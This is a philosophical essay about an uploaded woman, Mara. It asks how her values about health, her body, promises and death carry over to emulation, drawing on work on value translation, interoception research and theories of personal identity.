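A commenter on Dai's post raises the case of uploading directly. If someone believes that everyone's views should count equally, it is unclear what they should do when one person can make a huge number of copies, or when two minds merge. Suppose Mara and her two brothers vote on whether to sell their parents' house. The brothers want to sell and Mara doesn't, so she loses two to one. If she makes two copies of herself and each has a vote, she wins three to two. If each sibling has one vote regardless of copies, she still loses. Before uploading, both rules would have given the same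 result in every family vote, so the family's belief in equality had never required it to choose between them. The commenter suspects that many modern values rest on the same assumption, that nobody can divide, copy or merge a mind.

Dai also considers the possibility that some values have no acceptable translation. Many people dislike moral arbitrariness and would want a principled way to translate their values. But evolution built the everyday picture piecemeal, and there may be no principled way to get from it to physics. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes a technical version of this failure. An agent builds its own model of its surroundings, and its designers specify its goal with a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise". If the description matches nothing in the model, the agent can't act on its goal.

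Another commenter objects that the real difficulty is having too many solutions. If a translation only has to keep the change-collecting robot collecting change in the sort of house it was built for, a great many translations will work. This complaint fits well with Dai's, although the two may seem to contradict each other.

 Many translations may fit everything in Mara's old life, and she may have no principled reason to prefer any of them.

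### Rescuing a value

Most changes in people's picture of the world don't cause this problem. One of Dai's commenters remarked that learning apples are made of atoms had never made it harder to eat them. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky defends this attitude as a general rule in Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*.

Yudkowsky asks readers to suppose that people valued warmth in the outside world for its own sake, much as they want their friends to be happy and not just seem happy. Scientists then discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles. Someone imagines particles colliding, gets no feeling of warmth from the image, and despairs that the universe contains no real heat. He replies that the moving particles are the heat, and that there is as much of it as before. Her feelings respond automatically only to the familiar image of warmth, so she should learn to connect them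 to the new one. His rule is that when something people value turns out to consist of something else, they should by default keep valuing it under the new description.

Yudkowsky presents this as a claim about what people ought to do. He thinks "there is no such thing as heat" is also a claim about values, although it sounds like physics. Whoever says it assumes that heat could matter only if it were a basic ingredient of the universe, which he considers a strange requirement. His rule would help an upload who worried that her love for her daughter was "just arithmetic". If emulations can feel anything at all, the arithmetic is how she loves her daughter, just as neural activity was how the biological Mara did.

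Heat is an easy case because it corresponds closely to a single physical quantity. In Yudkowsky's harder case, people value the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fireplace as one thing, "warmth", and then learn that the two are hot in quite different ways. They might decide that there are two kinds of valuable warmth or change how they feel about one of them, and the rule doesn't determine which they should do. Mara's idea of health looks more like this case. If she used one word for sound tissue and for being able to climb stairs, she can't work out which of them her value should now apply to by learning how her emulation works.

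People also have theories about their values, and the theories can be wrong. Suppose people had believed that heat was a fluid called caloric, and that caloric made warm things good. When they learned that caloric didn't exist, they could look for whatever most resembled it, perhaps electricity. Yudkowsky thinks it would be more sensible to go back to their original feeling about warmth and start again from there, which he calls rewinding. Mara's grandmother might have taught her that a child is her mother's because the same blood runs in both of them. As an upload, Mara has no blood, but she can go back to the attachment that the saying was supposed to explain, rather than search the computer for a substitute for blood.

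Yudkowsky is less certain what to do with theories that didn't depend on a factual mistake. In his example, Alice believes in private property, then notices that her body constantly exchanges oxygen and carbon dioxide with a publicly owned atmosphere. She could translate her whole theory into a world of atoms, or she could go back to her feelings about ownership and reward and work out a new one. He gives arguments for both. He says most people's explicit moral theories are incoherent or evil, so starting again might be an improvement. But some of the things people value most are also explicit theories, such as the belief that all thinking beings should have rights, and nobody knows whether feelings alone would produce them again.

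Yudkowsky admits that rescuing a value isn't the only consistent response. Someone who is confused about heat could come to value the motion of particles, or could stop caring about warmth. Either way, she would have no inner conflict and no wish to change back, so wanting to be consistent gives her no reason to prefer one over the other. He can only appeal to people who are still undecided, and argue that it isn't very sensible to resolve their confusion by ceasing to care. He also suggests they ask what they would have valued if they had always known the truth.

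This admission matters a good deal for uploads. An upload who had lost all interest in her health might be calm about it, and she would pass any test that checked only for contradictions in what she now wants. But her calm would not comfort the original Mara, who agreed to the scan because she expected someone to go on caring.

### Whether real values survive

Some people think the worry is exaggerated, because genuine values survive any change in someone's picture of the world. People still valued one another after learning that humans are made of atoms, and a course in quantum mechanics doesn't usually change a student's taste in art. On this view only beliefs change. A boy who comes home from school expecting a cake and finds that his mother didn't bake one still wants cake. He has learned that the world contains less of what he wants than he thought. Similarly, someone who loses her faith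 would still value God if God existed, and she turns to the other things she cares about.

Their opponents reply that for many believers God, unlike a cake, is what makes other things good, so losing God changes the value of everything else. A devout person may be unable to see her future, unbelieving self as carrying on her purposes, even though her neighbours will see the same woman. Dai doesn't think loss of faith is a severe crisis, since a world of people and matter without gods is still fairly familiar.

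Defenders sometimes go further and suggest that values are, by definition, whatever survives such changes. That makes their claim true but uninformative. If Mara's upload stopped caring about her health, they could say Mara had never really valued it, and nothing she did in her life would count as evidence against them.

In most of the examples on the optimistic side, too, the new picture left people with the same choices as before. A student who learns quantum mechanics still has one body and one mother, and he doesn't have to decide whether to be copied. Uploading changes the choices. Still, the story of the cake points to a possibility that talk of translation can hide, which is that someone can lose what she values without any change in her values. Mara's upload could keep the wish for a healthy living body exactly as it was and accept that she will never have one.

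### Being wrong and meeting something new

De Blanc's agent believed the corridor had four positions, but it had been walking over five all along. Both of its models describe the same corridor, so the agent can use their predictions to test a proposed map from one model to the other.

Mara wasn't wrong in this way. She believed that she had one body and that nobody could restart her from a file, and at the time she was right. Her upload faces states that didn't exist when her values formed. Mathematicians would call her old value a partial function, meaning that it gives a number for some states and none for others. The upload therefore has to extend the value as well as translate it. If V is the old value and D is the set of states it covered, an extension V′ must give the same number as V for every state in D. That condition doesn't limit the numbers V′ gives to new states. With five new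 states, each worth either 0 or 1, there are 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, possible extensions, and all of them agree with everything Mara valued before.

De Blanc anticipated this problem in his closing remarks, where he imagines a designer who gives utilities for only some of the states in a model and wants the agent to generalise to the rest. He counts this among the difficult philosophical problems that remain.

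A map can still extend old values to new states by matching each new state to the old state it most resembles. But the upload and her daughter could agree on every prediction about what a robot body will do and what the guests will see, and still disagree about whether Mara is there. Better predictions wouldn't settle this, because they disagree about which resemblances matter.

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong groups both problems under the name "model splintering". He explains in AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) that a model splinters when the concepts underlying a goal break down. His example is the ether, the medium that physicists once thought carried light. When physicists gave up the ether, not all of their earlier results became false, but they had to extend those results into a new framework. *Concept Extrapolation* (2023), a primer on the idea, argues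 that AI alignment requires systems that can safely extend a goal from the context in which it was defined to a more general one.

Mara has less help than the physicists, who could check their new framework against experiments. For values, *Reward splintering for AI design* uses meta-preferences, which are preferences about how to revise one's preferences. They include consistency, simplicity, conservatism, respect for the individual and analogy with other values. If these still leave several possible ways to extend the old values, the paper recommends accepting that and using a conservative mix of them.

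Translation and extension can be hard to separate. Some philosophers think a person has always been a pattern that could in principle run on other hardware. If they are right, Mara was mistaken about what she was, much as people who believed in caloric were mistaken about heat, and part of her upload's task is to correct the mistake. But correcting it wouldn't settle whether she had valued the pattern or the single life in which it had always occurred.

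### A promise to be at a wedding

When her daughter was six, Mara promised to be at her wedding one day. She had two outcomes in mind, being in the room (worth 1) and missing the wedding (worth 0). Twenty years later, her upload can control a robot body in the room or talk to guests by video. She can also stay at work and send a copy of herself, made that morning, in a robot body. She and the copy won't share any memories of the day.

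The upload could interpret "being there" in at least three reasonable ways:

- Place: she is there if she herself controls a body in the room.
- Contact: she is there if she sees the wedding as it happens and can talk with her daughter.
- Company: she is there if her daughter has someone beside her who remembers bringing her up and loves her as Mara does.

| | Place | Contact | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
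| Mara in the room in her living body | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mara absent and out of touch | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upload in a robot body | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Upload on video | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy in a robot body, upload at work | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column maps the new cases to the two old ones in a different way. The columns match on everything Mara had in mind when she made the promise, but differ on the video and the copy. The robot body is acceptable in every column, but someone who thinks only Mara's living body will do must put 0 in all three new rows.

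Other things Mara said or did might rule out a map. If she once complained that her sister had missed a christening her sister joined by video, Contact looks doubtful. That wouldn't quite refute it, because her sister was at home in bed with flu, and an upload on a screen isn't. The copy would also judge the matter differently, because it remembers making the promise and controls a body in the room. By the Place reading, it has kept its promise, while the upload who stayed at work has broken hers.

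Suppose Mara can't decide between Place, Contact and Company, and gives them weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Attending by robot is then worth 1, video 0.3 and sending the copy 0.2. If the robot is reliable, she should choose it. But suppose it has only a 25% chance of arriving in time, and she must choose between it and video in advance. The robot is now worth 0.25, so she should choose video. If she then moves 0.1 of the weight from Contact to Place, video falls to 0.2 and she should choose the robot, although no fact about the wedding has changed. Her 0.3 for Contact comes only from her own sense of what she meant, whereas the 0.503 in de Blanc's corridor came from comparing predictions, and anyone could check it by running his program again.

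The conservative approach works well when one option satisfies every map, as the robot does. It helps less if her machine is too far away to control a robot without a long delay. She could then appear on the screen while a copy, running on a computer inside the robot, sat beside her daughter. That would satisfy Contact and Company but not Place, and with her original weights it would be worth 0.5.

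Mara could also ask her daughter, since she made the promise to her. Her daughter may know at once whether she wants Mara's company at the table or wants Mara to see the day. She can even release Mara from the promise. Mara has nobody to ask in the same way about her wish to stay healthy.

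## What is left to value in a body that is simulated?

Mara can ask what her old body did for her and how much of that a simulated body could still do, even though she can't learn from the old body what she meant by wanting to keep it healthy. Her old body did much of its work without her noticing.

### How a living body makes its needs felt

A human body stays alive only while certain quantities stay within limits. Its temperature has to remain near 37°C, and its blood has to carry enough oxygen, sugar, salt and water. Physiologists call this regulation homeostasis. Some of it happens automatically, as when blood vessels in the skin narrow in the cold. The rest requires the person to eat, drink or lie down, and hunger, thirst, pain and fatigue prompt her to do so.

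These feelings depend on interoception. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) defines this as the perception of signals from inside the body, such as those from the heart, gut and muscles. Some signals reach the brain through the spinal cord. Others travel along the vagus nerve, which bypasses the cord, or through the blood as hormones.

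Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin modeled this kind of regulation mathematically in 2014. In the model's simplest form, the drive to act is D = |h* − h|, where h is the current level of something the body regulates and h* is the level it needs. An action's reward value is the amount by which it reduces D. If Mara's blood sugar should be 5 units and has fallen to 4, a dinner that brings it back to 5 has a value of 1. If it is already 5, the same dinner raises it to 6 and has a value of −1. Real appetites are more complicated, but Michel Cabanac reported in 1971 that fasting volunteers enjoyed sweet drinks at first and found them unpleasant once they had taken in enough sugar.

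The brain has to estimate h from signals that usually go with it, so experimenters can produce the behaviour without the shortage. In 2011 Yexica Aponte, Deniz Atasoy and Scott Sternson used light to activate about 800 neurons that promote feeding in mice. Within minutes the mice ate voraciously, although they weren't short of food. Fatigue also depends on more than fuel. Carter, Jeukendrup and Jones found in 2004 that nine cyclists finished an hour-long time trial about 3% faster if they rinsed their mouths with a carbohydrate drink and spat it out.

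Pain usually accompanies damage or the threat of it. People born unable to feel pain often bite their tongues, burn themselves and wear out their joints without noticing. Pain can also continue long after an injury has healed, when there is nothing left to protect.

### Three bodies for an upload

A living body keeps the brain alive and also connects it to the world. Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, point out that uploading separates these functions, but they argue that an emulation would still need a body of some kind because the brain has no clear boundary between the parts that handle the body and the parts that think. The cerebellum, for example, helps with language as well as movement. This is a good argument that Mara's brain needs the kinds of signals a body sends, though it doesn't show that she needs a stomach.

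Besides sight, sound and touch, the signals would have to include the hormones that Zanichelli and colleagues mention. Body chemistry is probably the easier part to model, since it involves perhaps 2,000 to 2,500 small compounds whose levels mostly change over seconds or longer. But engineers couldn't leave it out, because if they set the carbon dioxide in Mara's simulated blood too high, she would feel she was suffocating, even though nothing in the computer breathes.

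They could give her one of three designs:

- A full body has simulated organs, glands and blood. Mara gets hungry, tires and catches simulated colds.
- A reduced body has skin, muscles and senses, but the engineers hold its internal levels at comfortable values, so she is never hungry or ill.
- With no body, her brain receives constant internal signals and communicates only by text.

Most writers on uploading seem to have the reduced body in mind. Oesterheld's *Values and acausal reasoning of whole brain emulations* assumes, as Hanson does, that uploads won't get sick, and adds that the taste of food can "presumably be simulated".

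In the full body, h is a number in the computer's memory. When it falls from 5 to 4, Mara's emulated neurons respond as they always did and she wants her dinner. Her simulated blood is short of sugar, but the computer that runs her isn't short of anything, and an engineer could end the shortage by typing 5. If nobody did, she might faint or just go on feeling hungry, depending on the program. The engineers could also give the reduced body an appetite by activating its hunger neurons three times a day. Mara would then feel hungry without even a simulated shortage, much like the mice.

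She would not feel the things that do threaten her. Her computer could overheat while she sat comfortably in a virtual garden. Engineers could connect her hunger to the battery of a robot that carried her computer, so that she felt hungry when the battery ran low. Her hunger would then signal a real need again, though for power rather than food, and it would do more to keep her running than hunger tied to simulated blood sugar does.

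### Emotion when the signals stop

Spinal cord injury is the closest humans come to losing the signals from their bodies. William James proposed in 1884 that an emotion is the perception of bodily changes. If he was right, people with injuries high on the cord, who lose the most signals, should feel the least emotion. Walter Cannon disagreed, partly because patients with such injuries still reported emotions.

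Hohmann (1966), in *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, tested this by interviewing 25 men with injuries at five levels, from the neck to the base of the spine. He asked each man to compare similar strong emotional experiences from before and after the injury. All five men with neck injuries said they felt less fear, four of them much less. One had dropped a cigarette in bed while alone and couldn't reach it. He eventually put it out, and found it odd that he hadn't been afraid. Another said he called himself afraid before a hard exam but no longer had the hollow feeling in his stomach. Of all 25 men, 24 reported less sexual excitement, but 23 reported becoming more sentimental, and many described a lump in the throat at goodbyes or films.

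Hohmann was paraplegic and knew all the men. Some had told an earlier interviewer that little had changed, and explained that they spoke differently to Hohmann because he was "one of us". They may have been franker with him or sensed what he expected to hear. Some were also comparing themselves with memories more than ten years old.

In *Spinal Cord Lesions, Peripheral Feedback, and Intensities of Emotional Feelings* (1991), Bermond, Nieuwenhuyse and colleagues repeated the study with 37 patients and a different method. Trained assistants asked about each experience separately, and patients marked which statements applied to it. Some statements were about the body, like having shaky hands, and others were about thoughts and wishes, like wanting comfort. Among the 23 patients who could recall comparable frights from before and after the injury, the average mental score rose from 10.8 to 13.1,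 while the bodily score stayed at 7.6. Patients with injuries higher on the spinal cord reported weaker bodily fear. But when all the patients rated changes in their own emotions, the averages indicated stronger emotion on 18 of 20 scales.

Later work hasn't settled the disagreement. Lucci and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Montoya and Schandry in which patients with spinal injuries were worse at sensing their own heartbeats and reported less intense emotion than healthy people. They also discuss a study by Pistoia and colleagues in which patients recognised emotional faces normally but had trouble assessing their own responses to frightening and angry scenes. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution*, a review, interprets the evidence as showing a marked reduction in emotion. Lucci and colleagues are more cautious, because many patients also have chronic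 pain or depression and all have had to rebuild their lives. They suggest comparing these patients with people who have had a breast or prostate removed.

The evidence is much stronger for a change in how fear feels than for a loss of fear. Without a body, Mara might still want to escape danger but notice that her stomach didn't turn. Her loss could be greater than any in these studies, since even patients with neck injuries keep their faces, their hormones and the vagus nerve. But engineers could restore her missing signals, which doctors can't yet do for the patients.

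### The body a brain expects

After an amputation, most people still feel the missing limb, and many feel pain in it. In 1996 Vilayanur Ramachandran and Diane Rogers-Ramachandran asked ten people who had lost an arm to look into an upright mirror, so that the reflection of the remaining hand appeared where they felt the missing one. Six of them felt the missing hand move when they moved the remaining hand. Five had painful clenching spasms in the missing hand, and four of them found relief when the mirror made it appear to open. In 2000 Peter Brugger and colleagues described a woman who was born without forearms or legs and still had vivid sensations of them, so the brain's representation of the body doesn't come entirely from past sensations in that body.

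Healthy people can also come to feel that an object is part of their body. In a 1998 experiment by Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen, ten people each put their left arm behind a screen and looked at a rubber arm on the table. The experimenters stroked the rubber hand and the hidden hand with two brushes, matching the strokes as closely as they could. After ten minutes, many participants said that they seemed to feel the touch where they saw the rubber hand, and that the rubber hand seemed to be their own. In a second test, people closed their eyes and pointed with their right hand to where they felt their left. After matched strokes, they pointed closer to the rubber hand, and the shift was larger in people who said the illusion had lasted longer. Peter Lush and colleagues reported in 2020 that people who respond strongly to suggestion also report a stronger illusion, so expectation may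 explain some of the effect.

According to Linssen and Lemmens, operators who control a robot while seeing through its camera soon feel present where the robot is. If someone then holds the robot over a cliff, the operators' skin responds as if they were in danger themselves. Linssen and Lemmens add that delays, or a mismatch between what the operators see and feel, spoil the effect.

All this makes it likely that Mara could come to feel at home in a well-made simulated body. It also suggests that removing her body might leave her with a phantom one, including an itch that could not be relieved by scratching. But a sense of ownership is weaker than the attachment she had to her living body, since a volunteer can feel that a rubber hand is hers and still leave it behind afterwards without regret.

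### Why Mara cared about her body

Mara had several reasons to care about her body, and the three designs preserve them to different degrees.

| Her body as | Full body | Reduced body | No body |
|---|---|---|---|
| A means of acting | Kept, including tiredness | Kept, without tiredness | Only what text can do |
| What pain warns about | Simulated damage | Little to protect | Nothing |
| A source of pleasure | Most pleasures | Taste without appetite | Pleasures of thought |
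| Part of who she is | Depends on the likeness | Depends on the likeness | Memory, perhaps a phantom |
| What others touch and know | Kept in a shared world or by robot | The same | Lost |

A body is fairly easy to replace as a means of acting. If Mara wanted strong legs to reach her daughter's third-floor flat, a robot that climbs stairs will do, just as a wheelchair and a lift do for other people. She may need practice to control it. Linssen and Lemmens doubt that a human brain could easily operate a snake's or a crow's body, because the brain lacks the circuits that produce those animals' movements.

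Mara disliked pain and also heeded it. In the full body, a burn still hurts, but an engineer can restore the simulated skin in a second, so she has little reason to heed the pain. She would have more reason if she were controlling a robot with an expensive hand. The reduced body could spare her most pain, and it would trivially satisfy her old wish to avoid injury, since it would have no tissue to injure.

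Pleasure is harder to keep on its own. With Mara's blood sugar fixed at 5, D is always zero, and dinner has no value in Keramati and Gutkin's model. It could still taste good, but she would never again enjoy eating when ravenous. Engineers who removed hunger out of kindness might therefore have to restore some of it. Pleasures can also move to other parts of the body. Two of Hohmann's patients found that an area in the middle of the back, just above where feeling stopped, had become sexually sensitive after their injuries.

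Mara's body was also part of who she was. On the biological view of personal identity it was all of her, but she needn't hold that view to care about her face or the scar from her daughter's birth. Engineers could reproduce the scar in either simulated body. The copy would have the right history in a way, because it would come from a scan of the scar that the surgeon's cut left. A different body might gradually change her. Linssen and Lemmens cite experiments in which people drew conclusions about their own character from how their avatars looked, and then behaved accordingly.

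Other people also have an interest in Mara's body. Her daughter knows her walk and the feel of her hand. Mara's own pleasant sensations would not replace these for the girl, but a robot with warm hands might, at least partly. Linssen and Lemmens note that uploads will have to keep to bodies that others can understand, since there is no point in expressing oneself through a sense the other person lacks.

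### Can anything matter to a body that can't fail?

Some philosophers would object that this comparison skips the question of whether a simulated body needs anything. Hans Jonas argued in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966) that an organism, unlike a stone, must keep rebuilding itself out of new matter or die, so it always has something at stake. He thought that concern begins with this need, and that a machine with sensors and motors but no needs of its own serves only the purposes of its builders.

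Evan Thompson developed the idea in *Mind in Life* (2007). Bacteria swim towards sugar, which is food because organisms live on it, not because of its chemistry alone. In work published in 2025, the neuroscientist Anil Seth connects this tradition with interoception. He thinks that brains regulate the body by predicting its internal state, and that emotion and the basic sense of being a self grow out of this regulation, which he traces down to the metabolism of single cells. He argues that consciousness may well depend on being alive, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. A simulated metabolism may leave nothing at stake, just as a simulated storm makes nothing wet.

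Connecting Mara's hunger to a battery wouldn't satisfy Jonas. If the battery runs out, the computer stays as it was, and someone can switch it on again next year. An animal soon begins to decay once its metabolism stops. Engineers could program the computer to erase Mara when the battery ran out, but she would then be in danger because of a rule they added, whereas an animal is in danger by its nature.

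Functionalists reply that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. *Misbehaving Machines* (Shores, 2011) cites Putnam's view that two systems can share a mind if their states correspond in a way that preserves how those states work together. An electronic computer could correspond in this way to a machine made of cogs, or to clerks with pencils and paper. If Mara's alarm at her daughter's cough has the same causes and effects in the emulation, then the cough matters to her as much as it ever did. Functionalists accept that a simulated storm gets nothing wet, but they think caring is more like calculating, because a simulated calculation is still a calculation, with a correct answer that people can use.

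Jonas may well be right that animals first cared about things because they could starve, but it doesn't follow that caring still depends on that risk. Mara's love for her daughter doesn't vary with her own risk of starving. A patient fed through a vein, by a pump with an alarm, worries about her children as much as before. Jonas could answer that the patient's cells are still alive and at risk, and that no living patient can show whether she would care without living cells. An emulation couldn't easily settle the question either, because a faithful one would insist that things mattered to it whether or not Jonas was right.

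The objection has some force even for someone who thinks Mara's upload is conscious. It is strongest for hunger and illness, which were about keeping tissue alive, because the upload has no tissue. It is much weaker for her wish to hold her daughter's hand, which was never mainly about her own survival.

### Dinner and exercise

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick tested whether people want more than feelings by imagining a machine that could give someone any experiences she liked while she floated in a tank. She might believe she was writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick thought people would refuse, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and because the machine would confine them to a world no deeper than people can make. In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 76.9% of the philosophers who answered the question said they wouldn't enter,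 and 13.3% said they would.

Some of that reluctance may come from attachment to the life people already have. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had always lived inside such a machine, and whether they would leave. Close to half of those who were told nothing about their real lives chose to stay. Mara's upload is in a similar position, except that she has no living body to return to.

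Chalmers argues in *Reality+* (2022) that virtual worlds differ importantly from Nozick's machine because the machine's experiences are planned in advance, whereas people in a virtual world make real choices and can meet one another. He thinks virtual objects really exist, as digital objects, and that a life among them can be as worthwhile as a life outside. He accepts that some virtual things, such as virtual flowers, aren't the real thing, but he counts a conversation in a virtual room as a real conversation.

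Dinner is partly like the flower and partly like the conversation. Suppose Mara always cooked for her daughter on Sundays. In a virtual kitchen she can still choose the recipe, burn the onions and talk to her daughter at the table. The meal won't nourish Mara, but she doesn't need nourishing, so she has lost almost nothing. If her daughter is still biological, though, she will leave the virtual table hungry. Part of what Mara wanted on Sundays was to feed her, and for that she would have to use a robot to cook real pasta.

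Only some of Mara's reasons to exercise remain. Running can strengthen her simulated heart only because the engineers wrote a rule that it should, and she could ask them to strengthen it directly, so her doctor's reason for telling her to run no longer applies. She could still want to reach the top of a virtual hill by her own effort, just as a walker might choose not to take the cable car. In the reduced body, a year of running would not change the stamina the engineers had set, but a year of tennis would still improve her serve, because the learning takes place in her emulated brain.

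## What counts as death for someone who can be paused, restored and copied?

Mara's new body can't bleed or wear out, so her upload won't die the way her grandmother did. It can still end in several ways, and Mara has to work out which of them, if any, is the thing she was afraid of. When a biological person dies, her experience ends and her family loses her for good. Several other things usually happen at the same time:

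- Her heart and lungs stop, and her tissue begins to decay.
- Her memories, skills and character no longer exist anywhere.
- Her plans stop, unless someone else takes them over.
- Her marriage ends, and her heirs inherit.

In *Imagining yourself as a digital person two sketches*, a friend tells an uploaded woman called Alice that she still seems dead, because surgeons cut up her brain to scan it. Alice answers that one thing that scares her about death is that no one like her would be left in the world. They agree about everything that happened in the operation, but the friend is thinking of Alice's brain, while Alice is thinking of her character, which outlasted it.

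### How medicine split the concept

Doctors faced a smaller version of this disagreement in the 1950s. Until then, a patient whose brain had stopped working soon stopped breathing, and her heart stopped within minutes. Mechanical ventilators could breathe for such a patient and keep her heart beating. In 1959 the French doctors Pierre Mollaret and Maurice Goulon described 23 patients in this state, which they called "beyond coma".

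In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors declare patients dead if they were in an irreversible coma. A doctor had to find that the patient responded to nothing, had no reflexes and didn't breathe when the ventilator was off for three minutes. A flat recording of the brain's electrical activity would help confirm this. The doctor also had to rule out extreme cold and sedatives, which can produce a similar state, and repeat the tests a day later. The committee gave practical reasons for the change: patients who would never wake burdened families and hospitals, and the old criterion was causing controversy over organs for transplant.

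American states began adopting the Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model law, in the early 1980s. Under the act, a person is dead if either her circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped or all functions of her entire brain have. The usual justification for the brain criterion was that the brain holds the body together as one organism, so that without it only a collection of organs remains. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon weakened that argument by collecting about 175 cases in which the body had survived for at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death, including one in which it had survived for more than 14 years. Some of these bodies grew, healed wounds and fought off infections.

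The case of Jahi McMath made the dispute public. Doctors in California declared the 13-year-old brain-dead in 2013, and her family moved her to New Jersey, where the law allows religious objections. She went through puberty there and died, by the older criterion, in 2018. American guidelines let doctors declare brain death while part of the brain still regulates hormones, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's phrase "all functions of the entire brain". A commission paused its work on revising the Act in 2023 because its members couldn't agree. Some philosophers think a person dies when she permanently loses the capacity for consciousness, even if she still breathes unaided.

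The dispute also concerns organ donors who are declared dead because their hearts have stopped. Surgeons may begin removing organs after about five minutes, although resuscitation might still work. Defenders of this practice say the loss of circulation is permanent, since the heart won't restart by itself and nobody will try to restart it. Critics reply that the law requires the loss to be "irreversible", and that a heart someone could restart hasn't stopped irreversibly. If an operator puts Mara's only backup in a vault and nobody ever opens it, her loss of function is permanent in the defenders' sense but reversible in the critics'.

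### Five cases and five views

Suppose that Mara's upload is conscious, and consider these events:

- Pause: an operator stops her for a year and then resumes her.
- Old backup: a fire destroys her machine, and the operator restarts her from a backup that is a year old.
- Deleted copy: the operator copies her, both copies run for a month, and the operator deletes one.
- Short-lived copy: Mara has a copy made at nine in the morning to do her accounts. It ends at five, as planned, while Mara carries on.
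- Erasure: the operator destroys every running copy and every backup.

Theories of personal identity differ on what counts as death because they differ on what makes someone the same person over time. On the biological view, a person is a living organism or a living brain, so Mara died in the scan if it was destructive and is still alive at home if it wasn't. Her upload isn't an organism, so it can't die in this sense, whatever the operator does. Fight Aging!'s *The Slow Death of the Self* defends the related view that an individual is a pattern together with the matter it is bound to. It suggests that a running emulation may be an endless series of individuals, each lasting a nanosecond, rather than one continuing thing.

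Psychological views, which descend from John Locke, hold that a person lasts as long as overlapping chains of memory, intention and character connect the stages of her life. Mara at 50 may not remember being 15, but she remembers being 30, and at 30 she remembered being 15. Since two copies in different rooms can't be one person, many of these theorists add that the chain must not branch.

On the further-fact view, personal identity is something beyond body and psychology, such as a soul. Richard Swinburne, who holds such a view, thinks that if someone divided in two, one of the resulting people might be her even though no evidence could show which.

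In *Philosophical Explanations* (1981), Robert Nozick proposed the closest continuer view, on which a later person is Mara if she developed from Mara, is close enough to her, and has no rival who is as close or closer. He compared this with the Vienna Circle, a group of philosophers whom the Nazis scattered. If a few members went on meeting in Istanbul and believed the others were dead, they could reasonably call themselves the Vienna Circle. They would have to reconsider if they learned that a larger group had been meeting in America.

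Derek Parfit argued that people should care about psychological connection rather than identity, even when that connection branches.

| | Biological | Psychological | Further-fact | Closest continuer | Parfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | No organism, so no death | Mara survives | No test could show | Mara survives | She loses nothing that matters |
| Old backup | No organism, so no death | Mara survives, minus a year | No test could show | Mara survives, if she has no rival | Like forgetting a year |
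| Deleted copy | No organism, so no death | One of two people dies | At most one was Mara | The two tied, so neither was Mara; one person dies | Most of what matters continues in the other |
| Short-lived copy | No organism, so no death | A separate person dies | At most one was Mara | Mara continues if she is closer than the copy | Like forgetting a day |
| Erasure | No organism, so no death | Mara dies | Mara dies, unless a soul outlasts the program | Mara dies | She loses everything that matters |

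The pause is the easiest case, and surgery offers some evidence that it isn't death. For certain operations on the aorta, surgeons cool a patient to about 18°C and stop her circulation, and her brain's electrical activity goes flat. She usually wakes with her memories and character intact, and nobody tells her family that she died and came back. If Mara were paused for a year, she would still miss a year of her daughter's childhood, which is a real loss, but one that a year in prison would also cause.

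The backup is harder for psychological theorists than the table suggests. Nothing Mara thought in the lost year affects the woman who wakes, so no chain of psychological connections runs forward from Mara's last day to the restoration. A chain does run back from that day to the moment of saving and then forward to the restoration, but a chain of that shape also connects two copies running side by side, who aren't one person. Ordinary lives contain no such chains, so the theory's defenders never had to say whether one is enough to make someone the same person.

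Nozick's rule has an odd result when the operator deletes one of two equal copies. While both are running, they tie, so neither is Mara. After the deletion, the remaining copy has no rival, and on a literal reading she becomes Mara because the other copy stopped existing. Chalmers notes that some people will find it unacceptable that their survival depends on outside facts like this.

"Erasure" may also be less final than it sounds. Mara would leave behind letters, videos, medical records and people who remember her, and Chalmers thinks a superintelligent AI might rebuild something close to her from such material. He leaves open whether that would be like waking her from a long coma or like making someone who resembles her.

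### What philosophers answered

In the 2020 PhilPapers Survey, 27.5% of the philosophers who answered the question said that someone whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation survives, and 54.2% said that she dies. When asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and rebuilds her from new matter, 35.2% said she survives and 40.1% said she dies. Asked about personal identity, 43.7% favoured a psychological view, 19.1% a biological view and 14.9% a further-fact view, and some chose more than one.

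Psychological views are much more popular than the belief that uploads survive. Doubts about consciousness probably explain part of the difference, since only 39.2% in the same survey accepted that some future AI systems would be conscious. People's theories do affect their verdicts. According to Chalmers, the 2009 survey found that supporters of a psychological view favoured survival in the teletransporter by 67% to 22%, while supporters of a biological view favoured death by 70% to 12%.

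Ordinary people seem to care about both the brain and the memories it holds. In 2005 Sergey Blok, George Newman and Lance Rips told participants a story in which surgeons move the brain of Jim, an accountant, into a robot after a car accident. Participants were most willing to call the robot Jim if it had his brain with the memories intact, and less willing if it instead had a computer loaded with the same memories.

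### Parfit's fission argument

Parfit published his argument in 1971 and developed it in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He starts from the fact that people have survived with only one working brain hemisphere. He supposes that either of his own hemispheres could support his whole mental life. He also supposes that he is one of identical triplets, and that an accident destroys his body and his brothers' brains. If surgeons moved one of his hemispheres into one brother's body and the other hemisphere were lost, Parfit would survive.

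Now suppose that both transplants work. Two people wake up, and each believes he is Parfit. There are four things one could say:

- Parfit doesn't survive. But he would have survived if either transplant had failed, and Parfit asks how a double success could be a failure.
- He survives as the man with the left hemisphere. Nothing about that man gives him a better claim than the other.
- He survives as the man with the right hemisphere, which is equally arbitrary.
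- He survives as both. But the two men can live in different countries and never meet, so it is hard to call them one person.

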